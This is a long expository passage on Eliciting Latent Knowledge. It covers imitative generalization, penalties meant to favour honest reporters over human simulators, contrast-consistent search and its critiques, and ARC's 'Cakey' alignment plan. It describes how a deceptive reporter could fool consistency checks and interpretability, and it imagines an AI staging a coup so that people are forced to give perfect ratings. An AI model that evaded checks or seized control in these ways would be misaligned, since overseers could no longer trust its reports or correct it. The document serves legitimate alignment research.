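*Notes on learning the prior* (2022) derives the formula from Bayes' rule. The probability of *Z* given the data is proportional to the prior probability of *Z* times the probability of the data given *Z*, and if the examples are independent, the logarithm of that product is the sum above. The *Z* with the highest sum is the hypothesis that a person would find most probable if she could take in all the data. Christiano also wanted *Z* to be able to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how quickly a disease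 spreads.

There are too many candidate *Z*s for people to judge each one, so models learn to imitate human judgements, and the developers collect fresh judgements as the search moves on to new candidates. When the search ends, people use the winning *Z* to label a random sample of the second collection of photos. A final model learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest. Each model then works only on cases like the ones it trained on, and people do the generalizing from snow to grass.

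In the SmartVault, the questions are camera recordings and plans, and the answers are the footage that followed. The search may use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would. If a fact about transistors improves forecasts of the footage, the search can add it to *Z* before anyone derives or explains it. The operator's labels can then reveal the errors of a reporter limited to what people could have learned through science, which answers the cost argument. In 2020 Christiano hoped the scheme would remove one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles for debate and amplification, but said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it could work.

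### A good forecast with no diamond in it

Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalization even more speculative than debate and amplification, but again assume that its technical problems have solutions. The hope is that the search will add to the owner's picture of the world and leave the rest alone, so that she learns about transistors and still means the same thing by "diamond" and "robber". Nothing in the objective ensures this. Here is an invented comparison between two candidates for the vault:

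| Candidate *Z* | Log prior | Log fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar picture with extra facts, keeps "diamond" | −1,000 | −20,000 | −21,000 |
| Opaque simulation that forecasts footage | −5,000 | −10,000 | −15,000 |

People find the simulation much less plausible, but it wins by 6,000 because its forecasts are much better. The owner who adopts it can run the simulation on a plan and say what the camera will show, but not where the diamond will be, because she recognises nothing in the simulation as a diamond. Her labels now describe only the footage, which anyone could already see.

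People's preference for familiar concepts also matters less as the data grow. If the fits in the table come from 10,000 recordings, the simulation gains one unit per recording and makes up for its lower prior after the first 4,000. The developers could give the prior more weight, but they would have to multiply its weight by more than 2.5 to reverse the result here. They would then be choosing a predictor they know is worse, while someone less careful could use the better one.

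The dog example was easier because the answers in its data were breed names, so a *Z* that couldn't be used to talk about breeds would have scored badly. In the vault example, the data contain only footage, so a *Z* scores no worse for leaving out the diamond.

A candidate might also use the word "diamond" to mean something else. Christiano and colleagues think that is just as bad, and worse if the human doesn't notice. They mention the more hopeful possibility that people need gradient descent only for narrow models of things like transistors and can keep their ordinary understanding of everything else. They leave it aside because they want a method that still works if the most useful models turn out to be broad and incomprehensible.

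### How the concepts might differ

The standard example of an ontology mismatch is the deeper physics mentioned earlier, where people might think in terms of rigid bodies and the AI in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find such cases convenient for illustration but don't think they are very likely.

An AI could also use concepts at a higher level than ours. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. It could presumably still predict what individual people will say, which is the ability a human simulator needs.

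They worry by far the most about messy mismatches, the tangles of heuristics and correlations described earlier, which people might not recognise as abstractions at all. Their evidence is that, in 2021, they recognised some computations inside large language models and couldn't recognise many others. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't yet found. They also thought some of the computation might be alien, have no short explanation, and become harder to understand as models surpass people. Researchers would fail to recognise many computations in either case, so this evidence does little to decide between the two possibilities.

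Mismatch between the AI's variables and the developers' makes it hard even to define an honest answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) calls an answer about a variable honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable. This definition requires the AI to have the variable, so the paper assumes that developers and AI share all of them. It leaves mismatch to future work, including the question of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

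Even when the AI and the evaluator share variables, training on correct feedback can provably go wrong. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training procedure has no preference among equally capable models, it may produce a human simulator, a model that imitates the evaluator. A mismatch in variables also removes a possible remedy. If the AI has a variable for the diamond, a developer with good enough tools might find it and read its value. If it has none, the developer has to work out how the AI's other variables translate into facts about the diamond.

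### Reading the code of the universe

The owner now has a model that predicts well, and she wants to use it to answer questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues say this brings them "back to square one". She can return to the baseline strategy of training on easy cases, but that strategy may produce a human simulator.

She may not be stuck, because understanding an existing model might take much less work than discovering one. Imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns the result into video. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules. With the code, people could watch the simulation produce footage of themselves walking around, and look for the parts of the computation that correspond to people, rooms and chairs. The true correspondence might be obvious once they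 found it, and the whole job might take a few years.

If people can recognise a correct translation, developers might be able to turn that ability into a training objective for the reporter. Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people could recognise one for any model the breaker might choose, not just a claim that they probably could. Nobody would have to carry out the procedure during training, as long as there was a convincing case that a team of people, or a large debate or amplification tree, could do so given enough time.

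Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), a forerunner of the ELK report, gives one clue to what such a test could look like. Suppose a camera shows a cat, either because there is a cat or because someone has hacked the camera. A small change to the situation could move the real cat slightly to the left, or leave a visible fault in the hacked image. A correct translation should give similar descriptions of similar situations. The human simulator instead describes the perfect hack as a cat and the slightly faulty one as a hacked camera, so its answer changes sharply when the situation has barely changed.

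Christiano liked this idea but couldn't make it work. A developer would need to know which states of the AI's model count as neighbours, and Christiano saw no way to learn that except by using the observations, as the human simulator does.

The simulated universe is also a favourable example. A simulation that runs on a few regular laws is close to the physical mismatch, which the ELK report considers unlikely and probably among the easier kinds to translate. It is less clear that someone studying a mass of correlations would come to understand them.

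### How Christiano arrived at the problem

Christiano started from a more alarming case, in which gradient descent produces an agent that competently pursues its own goal. One response is to capture what the agent knows in *Z* without keeping the agent, and to have people make the decisions.

Imitative generalization fails if the agent's goal is simple in terms of its own model and people's goals are not. Suppose an agent wants a certain sensor to give a high reading. Its model represents the reading directly, so it can start planning. People who receive the same model care about a diamond, which the model doesn't represent in any form they can find. They can't use the model to make good plans or to tell whether the agent's plans are dangerous. According to the ELK report, ontology identification emerged from this as the most obvious core difficulty for the approach.

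In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (May 2021), Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether learning to predict human answers was a fairly unimportant special case of alignment or one of its core difficulties. A few weeks later, in the post on world-model mismatches, he separated two worries that discussions of ontology usually combine.

Translating an AI's knowledge into human concepts may lose something important. If an AI fills the world with tiny machines for which people have no concept, the translated account may contain the false claim that humans are in control. Christiano had expected this problem to be severe but came to think it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people do understand. For example, the machines might nudge apparently random events in people's brains so that they choose to make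 more paperclips. An AI that understands this effect could report that the supposedly random events all favour paperclips, without explaining the machines.

The other worry, that corrupted observations will mislead a human simulator, remained. Christiano also gave a different reason from the one in the Game of Life example why the human simulator might be simpler than the direct translator. People form their picture of the world through something like a search for simple models that predict well, so the human model that the simulator needs should have a fairly short description. He saw no such reason to expect a short translation. He called the argument shaky and thought someone should check it on concrete examples.

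### Writing down and judging so much knowledge

The ELK report grants that the search for *Z* works, but proponents of imitative generalization saw serious problems with the search too. A search over long texts has no gradient to follow, so it may be much harder than training a network directly. Christiano suggested that people could propose hypotheses and small changes to them, and a model could learn to imitate these proposals and guide the search.

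Text may also be a poor way to record this kind of knowledge. Barnes points out that it is probably much easier to teach someone dog breeds with pictures than with written instructions, and humans are good at vision. Nobody knows how to write usable instructions for predicting how a protein folds. A text containing everything a large network knows might also run to trillions of words. Christiano suggested storing it inside another model that expands it on request, and using debate or amplification to find the passages relevant to each question.

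Using such a text is still easier than judging it. To label one photo, a person needs only the entries on dogs that look similar, but to judge *P*_H(*Z*), they have to consider all of *Z*. Suppose *Z* states that a door opens only for the owner in person, that the owner was abroad all Monday, and that the door opened on Monday. These statements contradict each other only when all three are taken together. A *Z* with 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples to check. *Notes on learning the prior* considers this evaluation the bigger obstacle, because people can look at only a small part of *Z* at a time.

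The alternative is to make *Z* a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. Barnes observes that if the notes identify the circuits for ears, tails and fluffy coats, even a blind person could label photos by checking which circuits respond, so nobody has to put the details of vision into words. But someone has to make sure the notes are true. A network whose snow detector is labeled "husky" does just as well on the training photos. Barnes hopes the human prior would rule this out, because a person would find it implausible that snow alone, without ears or a tail, activates a husky detector. That works for a person who already knows what snow and dogs are. With an unfamiliar model, a person would have to know what its parts represent before they could tell that a note is wrong.

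In June 2021, Christiano wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that he expected imitative generalization to sometimes need neural networks to translate between what a model is thinking and human language. He wrote that it would then run into many of the difficulties of simply training a model on easy questions. He described this as a change in his view.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, later thought that a *Z* made of network weights was a likely endpoint. *Notes on learning the prior* asks whether the scheme would then collapse into "microscope AI", the proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network as an agent. In a comment on the *Notes*, Irving argued that people could understand the statistical part of such knowledge only by making simplifying assumptions. Safety would then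 require either that what the simplified version misses fits within the available safety margins, or that "something like ELK works", so that developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

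## Can looking inside the model get round the problem?

If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever there are trustworthy labels, training has to choose between them on other grounds. Christiano and colleagues turn to how a reporter arrives at its answers. They add a penalty, called a regularizer, that depends on the reporter's size, speed or structure. Training then minimises

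question loss + *λ* × penalty

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins. The builder needs a penalty that always falls more heavily on the human simulator, and tries five.

### Size and speed

A penalty on complicated reporters already failed in the Game of Life example, where the translator had to store long patterns of cells. The builder can improve the penalty by training a reporter to answer only one question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator then has to store only a few concepts, while the human simulator gets no smaller. Even one trustworthy answer would help, because developers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

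But a single concept can also take many parameters to translate. Suppose the human model takes 10 million parameters, whatever the predictor. A translator for "diamond" might take 1 million if the predictor tracks solid objects, 5 million if it tracks molecules, and 50 million if it tracks the fields of fundamental physics. The penalty then selects the translator for the first two predictors and the human simulator for the third. Christiano and colleagues don't consider such a stack of physical theories realistic, and they acknowledge that the physical world has only finite complexity. They use the example to show that the translator's size has no obvious upper limit, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model.

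Penalising computation time is more promising. To answer one question, the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the footage, whereas the translator may only have to look up a few values the predictor has already computed. But this advantage also shrinks when the predictor is very large. If it has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to visit many of them to answer almost any question. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell in a pattern, and that work grows faster than the work of human inference.

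However, the simulator can need more computation too, because it makes the best inference it can from the footage, and some inferences are extremely hard. The predictor has already done much of this work in its own terms, and the translator can reuse it. If the training questions were hard enough, the simulator might need far more time than the translator to answer them correctly.

The breaker replies that hard training questions may not give the translator an advantage over the simulator. A question about an encrypted message is very hard for the simulator, but if the predictor can't decrypt the message either, the translator also gets it wrong. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but take little computation to answer from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset of such questions exists. They thought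 this counterexample offered much more hope than the earlier ones and left the idea open for further research.

### The robber who tampers first

The predictor produces the forecast footage last, after it has computed the facts about the diamond, so it seems suspicious for a reporter to depend on the footage. The builder therefore lets the reporter choose which internal values to read, and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without being penalized.

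Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera that later tears. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because that determines what a person will believe.

The breaker describes a robber who instead tampers with the camera first, so that it will always show the diamond in place. He will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is.

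In an invented example, the predictor needs 400 units of computation to establish that the camera will never reveal a theft, 700 to establish whether the theft happens, and 1,000 to forecast the footage. The translator uses 700 units and the original human simulator uses 1,000. The reporter with the shortcut uses only 400, and answers that the diamond is safe. The shortcut doesn't reduce its accuracy in training, because people's beliefs are correct in the training cases.

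This bad reporter looks for evidence about the real diamond, as the translator would, but it also mistakenly accepts evidence about people's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues thought developers might be able to exploit this. If the best reporter under some penalty has to contain a translator along with various shortcuts, developers could try to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. They would use imitative generalization to search for information that helps people do well under the same penalty, and people would then use only the translator when they wanted true answers. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator in this way.

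### Reporters that fit only one predictor

The builder's fourth idea is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, a translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. With a different predictor, those variables would mean something else and the translator's answers would be gibberish. The human simulator only needs to find the actions and footage, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

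Nobody can count all possible predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate the number indirectly. They search for the simplest alternative predictor whose forecasts still fit the reporter's answers. If a much simpler one would do, the reporter says little about the predictor that developers actually trained. The penalty is roughly the size of the reporter plus the part of the predictor's size that the reporter doesn't account for. A translator's parameters can then do two jobs, because a description of how human concepts appear in the predictor is also a partial description of the predictor. Some invented sizes show when this helps:

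| Predictor's size | Reporter | Reporter's size | Unaccounted part of predictor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Direct translator | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 1,000 | Human simulator | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |
| 20 | Direct translator | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 20 | Human simulator | 100 | 15 | 115 |

The translator wins easily with the large predictor, but the small one leaves too little to account for, so the translator's own size outweighs what it contributes.

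A bad reporter could also store a description of the predictor, check a few variables against it before each answer, and produce nonsense if they don't match, so that it works with only one predictor. In the example, storing the large predictor would raise the human simulator's total to 1,100, but storing the small one only to 120.

The counterexample therefore needs a predictor that has a short description but takes an enormous amount of computation to run. A simulation of physics might be like this, because the same few laws apply to every atom. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a good predictor also needs information about what the room probably contains, including people with human psychology, and that this takes a long description. They expected this not to help, because the human simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well as the translator does. But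 they did not consider the question completely settled, and saw significant promise in this penalty where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which seemed to them to be the typical case.

### Comparing answers across cases

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers in different situations. A reporter that describes two nearly identical cases very differently is probably a human simulator, as in Christiano's example of the hacked camera and the cat. The ELK report adds a statistical version that doesn't require finding two similar cases.

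Suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans also have a harmless-looking feature *X*, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that *X* can corrupt the camera, so it gives tampering a 49% chance when *X* is present. People can notice *X* but don't know that it matters, so they still think the chance of tampering is 1%.

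The predictor now expects the diamond to look safe in about 50% of the cases with *X*. The human simulator explains this forecast as a person would. Since a person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, the simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond really is safe. It reports almost no chance of both, because either is enough to explain the footage. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and about a 0.5% chance of both, as expected if the two are independent. Developers could look for the strong negative correlation between tampering and safety in the human simulator's reports and penalise it.

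A bad reporter could respond by starting from the human simulator's answers, finding combinations of events that are likely to show a suspicious correlation, and adjusting its answers in the opposite direction. It would need to find where people's expectations about the footage are wrong, but running a model much smaller than the predictor many times might be enough for this. If the human model has size *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal many of the same errors as the predictor would. Running it a million times would take computation proportional to 2,000,000*N*, far less than one run of a predictor of size 10¹²*N*.

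Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always a way to pass any set of consistency checks without answering truthfully, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that a reporter could always find it with little computation. The reporter has no information about which of exponentially many other situations developers will compare with the current one. In a similar setup from complexity theory, a weak examiner questions two provers who can't communicate. The examiner can verify far more than with a single prover, because neither prover knows what the other has been asked, so a false story is very hard to keep consistent. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight".

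They left computation time and consistency the most open of the five penalties, and hoped to use them together. They first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the translator. By the end of the report, several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones.

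If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. Only one reporter would have to be honest to catch a given danger. This assumes that bad reporters fail by agreeing with people, so it would stop working if training rewarded any reporter for raising alarms. They thought such methods could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to contain their own learning or planning processes.

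They were probably most excited about a vaguer idea, asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. The translator's answers might fit this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each of the two facts and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to understand something about the predictor's computation, which is also the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

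### One neuron or a complicated function

In the easiest case for interpretability, a single neuron in the predictor is active when there is a diamond in the room. A researcher who finds this neuron can read its value and doesn't need a reporter. To check whether the neuron represents the diamond or what people will believe about it, the researcher could look at how it connects to other neurons. Presumably, only a neuron for beliefs would depend on what the camera shows. Fine-tuning a reporter should also work in this case, because a penalty on complex readings would lead to the same neuron.

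In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a complicated function of many internal values, and in the worst cases the function takes longer to describe than the predictor itself. A good match with known answers is then weak evidence that the function captures the concept. Thirty neurons that are each either on or off can form over a billion patterns, so 10,000 recordings might all produce different patterns. If they do, any list of 10,000 yes-or-no answers, even a random one, will match some function of those thirty neurons.

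A function can also contain the structure a researcher hopes to find in the network. For example, a function could extract the forecast footage from the predictor and then work out where a person would believe the diamond to be. One of its intermediate values would be a position for the diamond, which changes when a robber appears to carry the diamond away and stays the same when nothing appears to happen. This value would pass a test of whether it behaves like the position of a diamond, even though the network supplied only footage and the concept of a diamond came from the function. Christiano and colleagues warn of this when they write that a reporter can "make up" the structure that evaluators or interpretability researchers are looking for.

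Researchers therefore need a way to choose between readings of the same network. Christiano and colleagues expect them to check whether readings of different parts fit together, and to judge which reading is least likely to rely on invented concepts. These judgements serve the same purpose as the penalties on reporters. If researchers could write them down completely, they would have a plausible solution to ELK, which developers could use as a training objective or as instructions for automated interpretability. Otherwise, researchers won't know whether the methods that worked on today's networks will work on more powerful ones.

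### Does interpretability need a solution to ELK?

For questions such as where the diamond is, interpretability and ELK are nearly the same problem, so neither has to be solved first. Suppose researchers have a complete rule *S*(*f*, *M*) that scores a reading *f* of a network *M* and always gives the correct reading the highest score. Developers could train a reporter to maximise *S*, and if the training succeeded and the rule was practical to apply, they would have solved ELK. Conversely, a solution to ELK would produce an honest reporter for any network, and that reporter would itself be a correct reading of the network for the questions it can answer.

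This near-equivalence depends on ARC's worst-case standard and its limit on how much work a solution can require. A team might spend three years on one network and correctly identify how it represents the diamond, relying on judgement that they couldn't write down. They would have their answer for that network but no rule for the next one. A team might also find a correct rule that takes years to apply to each network, which ARC would not count as a solution because it is too slow.

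An honest reporter doesn't do everything that interpretability researchers want. It could be a large, opaque network that correctly reports whether the diamond is in the room but reveals nothing about how the predictor works. Someone who wants to know which part of a network causes a certain mistake would still have to investigate that separately.

Debate can succeed on its own terms and still miss the fact about transistors, but interpretability researchers can fail to solve ELK only by falling short of their own goal of finding out what every part of a network represents. If they reached it, they would also have found the network's representation of the diamond, or a set of representations that together determine where it is. ARC's argument shows that this goal includes a way to tell correct readings from invented ones, which is easy to overlook while the concepts are simple.

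Christiano and colleagues call ELK and interpretability "extremely closely related" and consider the difference in method more important. They want a worst-case solution, while interpretability researchers usually study existing networks and hope to extend what they learn. A year after the ELK report, another group proposed a complete rule for finding true answers in a network's activations, so it can be tested.

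### A search for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find out what a language model knows without using labels or relying on what the model writes. It is based on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a model are likely to share. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

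CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the language model on both and records the activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from the last word, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

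It then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. With *p*(*x*⁺) for the "Yes" text and *p*(*x*⁻) for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero. To answer a question, CCS averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

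The loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", since a probe that reverses every answer can achieve the same loss. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also describe how one could in principle choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined by "and".

They tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. With one model left out because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, after correcting their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to how the researchers worded the questions.

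In another test, Burns and colleagues wanted to show that a model could write something false while its activations still contained the truth. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed that the model behaved similarly when the earlier questions had correct answers, so its accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual, not because it contained false answers.

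Burns and colleagues wrote that, unlike ARC, they treated ELK as an empirical problem on which people could make progress with existing models, not as a worst-case theoretical one. They acknowledged that CCS needs the model to be actively evaluating whether a text is true, and that they had not tested CCS on models that lie. Their datasets consisted of questions people already knew the answers to. A probe for what people would believe could have done just as well on these questions as a probe for truth, so the results could not show which kind of probe CCS had found.

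### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss does not pick out knowledge. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe outputs *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)², which is also 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answer to each question is just *h*.

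The same substitution works for the human simulator. Let *h* be 1 whenever a person watching the footage would answer "yes". This feature satisfies the CCS loss perfectly, even when the person is wrong. People's beliefs about a question and its negation are about as consistent as the truth, so we can't use a consistency check to distinguish what people believe from what is true.

A second theorem covers probes that don't output exactly 0 or 1. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value changes its answer to a question. Farquhar and colleagues proved that doing this on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, using a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. Any probe can therefore be turned into a probe for any other yes-or-no feature with the same loss.

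These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, and a simple linear probe may be unable to express them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the result depends on what the training procedure happens to favour. The same is true of ARC's baseline strategy.

Experiments showed that real probes did find other features. In the first, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review and used CCS to look for whether the review was positive. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and clustering, also mostly found the word.

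A real dataset is unlikely to contain such a distraction, so the next experiment used an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow users' requests), the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

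In the third experiment, the prompt explained, with examples, that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It did not state her opinion about the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given for texts about companies, but did well on other topics. The two standard methods still mostly gave the correct topic.

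The experiments with Alice come closest to ARC's concern, because if a model can represent another person's view, a probe might find that view instead of the model's own knowledge. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. For example, when the prompt stated her opinion, the probe could have detected only whether the word she used matched the final word of the text. The probe still failed to find the model's knowledge, but this possibility weakens the evidence that the model contains something like a human simulator.

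They also found that accuracy on questions about common misconceptions changed when they told Chinchilla to interpret the questions literally. Such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that finds what a model knows. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without checking for logical consistency. Burns and colleagues had already reported that a version of it reached 70.1%, only 1.1 percentage points below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in language models. The banana experiment suggests that both methods detect a prominent feature, whether or not that feature is truth.

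*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption similarly. CCS subtracts the averages, which removes the most prominent difference between the texts, their last word. CCS then works only if knowledge is the next most prominent difference, which may not be the case.

A more elaborate rule might avoid distractions like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems, because powerful models can probably simulate other people's beliefs, which would also pass new consistency checks. They also disagree with Burns's suggestion that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that researchers could list them and find the right one. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing many superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so the list could be long.

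### Back to labels

CCS was influential for a time, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built on it in its ELK project. The usual alternative is to train probes with labels, which several groups were already doing when the critique appeared. Labels solve the problem with "Banana" because a probe that detects the last word would get about half the labelled reviews wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used labelled probes as an upper limit on what CCS could achieve, and these probes worked well in all their experiments.

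But Farquhar and colleagues see two problems with relying on labels to elicit knowledge. People can only label what they think is true, or what they think the model knows, and there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what it does know. Correct labels are also especially hard to get for a system that knows things people don't. They leave open whether this would be harder to overcome than the problems of methods without labels.

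A labelled probe acts as a small reporter trained on easy questions, so, like the reporter in ARC's baseline strategy, it may turn out to be a human simulator. A linear probe is too small to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which gives some protection. But it could still simulate human judgment if the language model already represents what people would believe and the probe can read that directly.

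## Would solving it be enough to align a powerful system?

If a method for training reporters always produced the direct translator, the SmartVault's owner could ask whether the diamond will still be in the room and rely on the answer. But a powerful AI system would affect much more than one room, and she could not judge from the diamond's location whether a plan is good for everyone else. The sufficiency claim is that honest answers to equally simple questions would still be enough if developers combined them with other methods to build a reward that a powerful system could safely maximise. ARC announced its report as the clearest way to understand how the problems it works on fit into a plan for solving alignment in the worst case. The report describes that plan in only a few paragraphs, mainly through the example of an AI that bakes cakes.

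### Cakey

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the most efficient way to produce an extremely intelligent AI is to train it to make delicious cakes. This AI, Cakey, is the unaligned benchmark, and it gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake. Once it is smart enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake 10 forever. The example is deliberately silly, but they think their remedy for Cakey would work for any reward that depends on the consequences of an AI's actions.

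The idea is to obtain the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have developed, without ever training an AI to get high cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants make cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. Solve ELK, because the most helpful instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". The solution connects the model of the world in the instructions to things people care about, such as whether someone is alive.
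3. Have the assisted person score predicted futures, using the model from step 1 and the translation from step 2.
4. Train a reward model to imitate these scores, then use it to train a new system, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

The cakes only measure knowledge. If people who follow the instructions can bake as well as Cakey, the instructions presumably contain whatever Cakey had learned about ingredients, ovens and the people who give the ratings. In step 3, the assisted person uses this knowledge to judge whether she would want a given future. A coup that ends in perfect ratings would get a very low score, because she can ask what happened to the people who give the ratings.

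### Plans that need each other

Step 1 relies on imitative generalization and amplification, and the person who scores futures in step 3 also needs amplification. Both are among the methods that supposedly fail without a solution to ELK, so the plan might seem circular if ELK also needs them.

The two sides of this circle do different jobs, so one can start before the other is finished. Imitative generalization finds a model that predicts well, though people may be unable to read it. ELK lets people ask that model simple questions, and amplification lets one person ask and weigh far more of them than she could alone. Christiano and colleagues also describe two AI systems debating which of two possible people should make future decisions. Each debater must ultimately support its predictions by asking the model questions, which an honest reporter answers. ELK therefore lets the debate end with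 an honest answer, whereas an ordinary debate about the vault ends with a human judge looking at a picture that may be fake.

The methods are harder to separate in training the reporter. One proposal uses an AI critic to catch mistakes in the training labels, but a sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything. The hope is to use amplification or debate to ensure that the critic is aligned, with trustworthy assistants at each stage helping to train trustworthy successors. This works like a proof by induction. The first assistants have to be simple enough for people to check, and every later round has to preserve their trustworthiness.

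Even if the reasoning is not circular, the sufficiency claim requires more of these methods than the insufficiency claim did. The argument that amplification and imitative generalization leave ELK unsolved only needed the assumption that they have no other problems. Carrying out the cake plan requires solving those problems, including obfuscated arguments and the difficulty of judging a text too long for anyone to read. If, purely for illustration, amplification and imitative generalization each had the same 50% chance of success that Christiano gave ELK, and the three were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be one in eight.

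### Why simple answers might be enough

The person in step 3 can't just ask how good a future will be, because narrow elicitation covers only plain questions with clear answers. Judging the distant future might require concepts that nobody has yet, for instance to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that solving ELK would be enough, because checking that a future is good is similar to checking that a diamond is safe. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their later selves. Christiano and colleagues also expect borderline cases to be rare in the futures worth choosing. If it is unclear whether people are still alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and the AI can reject that future without deciding whether they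 are.

People judging a predicted future most want to know why the humans in it look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded it. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures in view might be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In all these cases, the scene looks normal only because somebody did extra work to make it look that way. The reporter has to tell people when the ordinary explanation is false. It doesn't have to describe the true one, and may say that the scene came about by chance or for reasons beyond human understanding.

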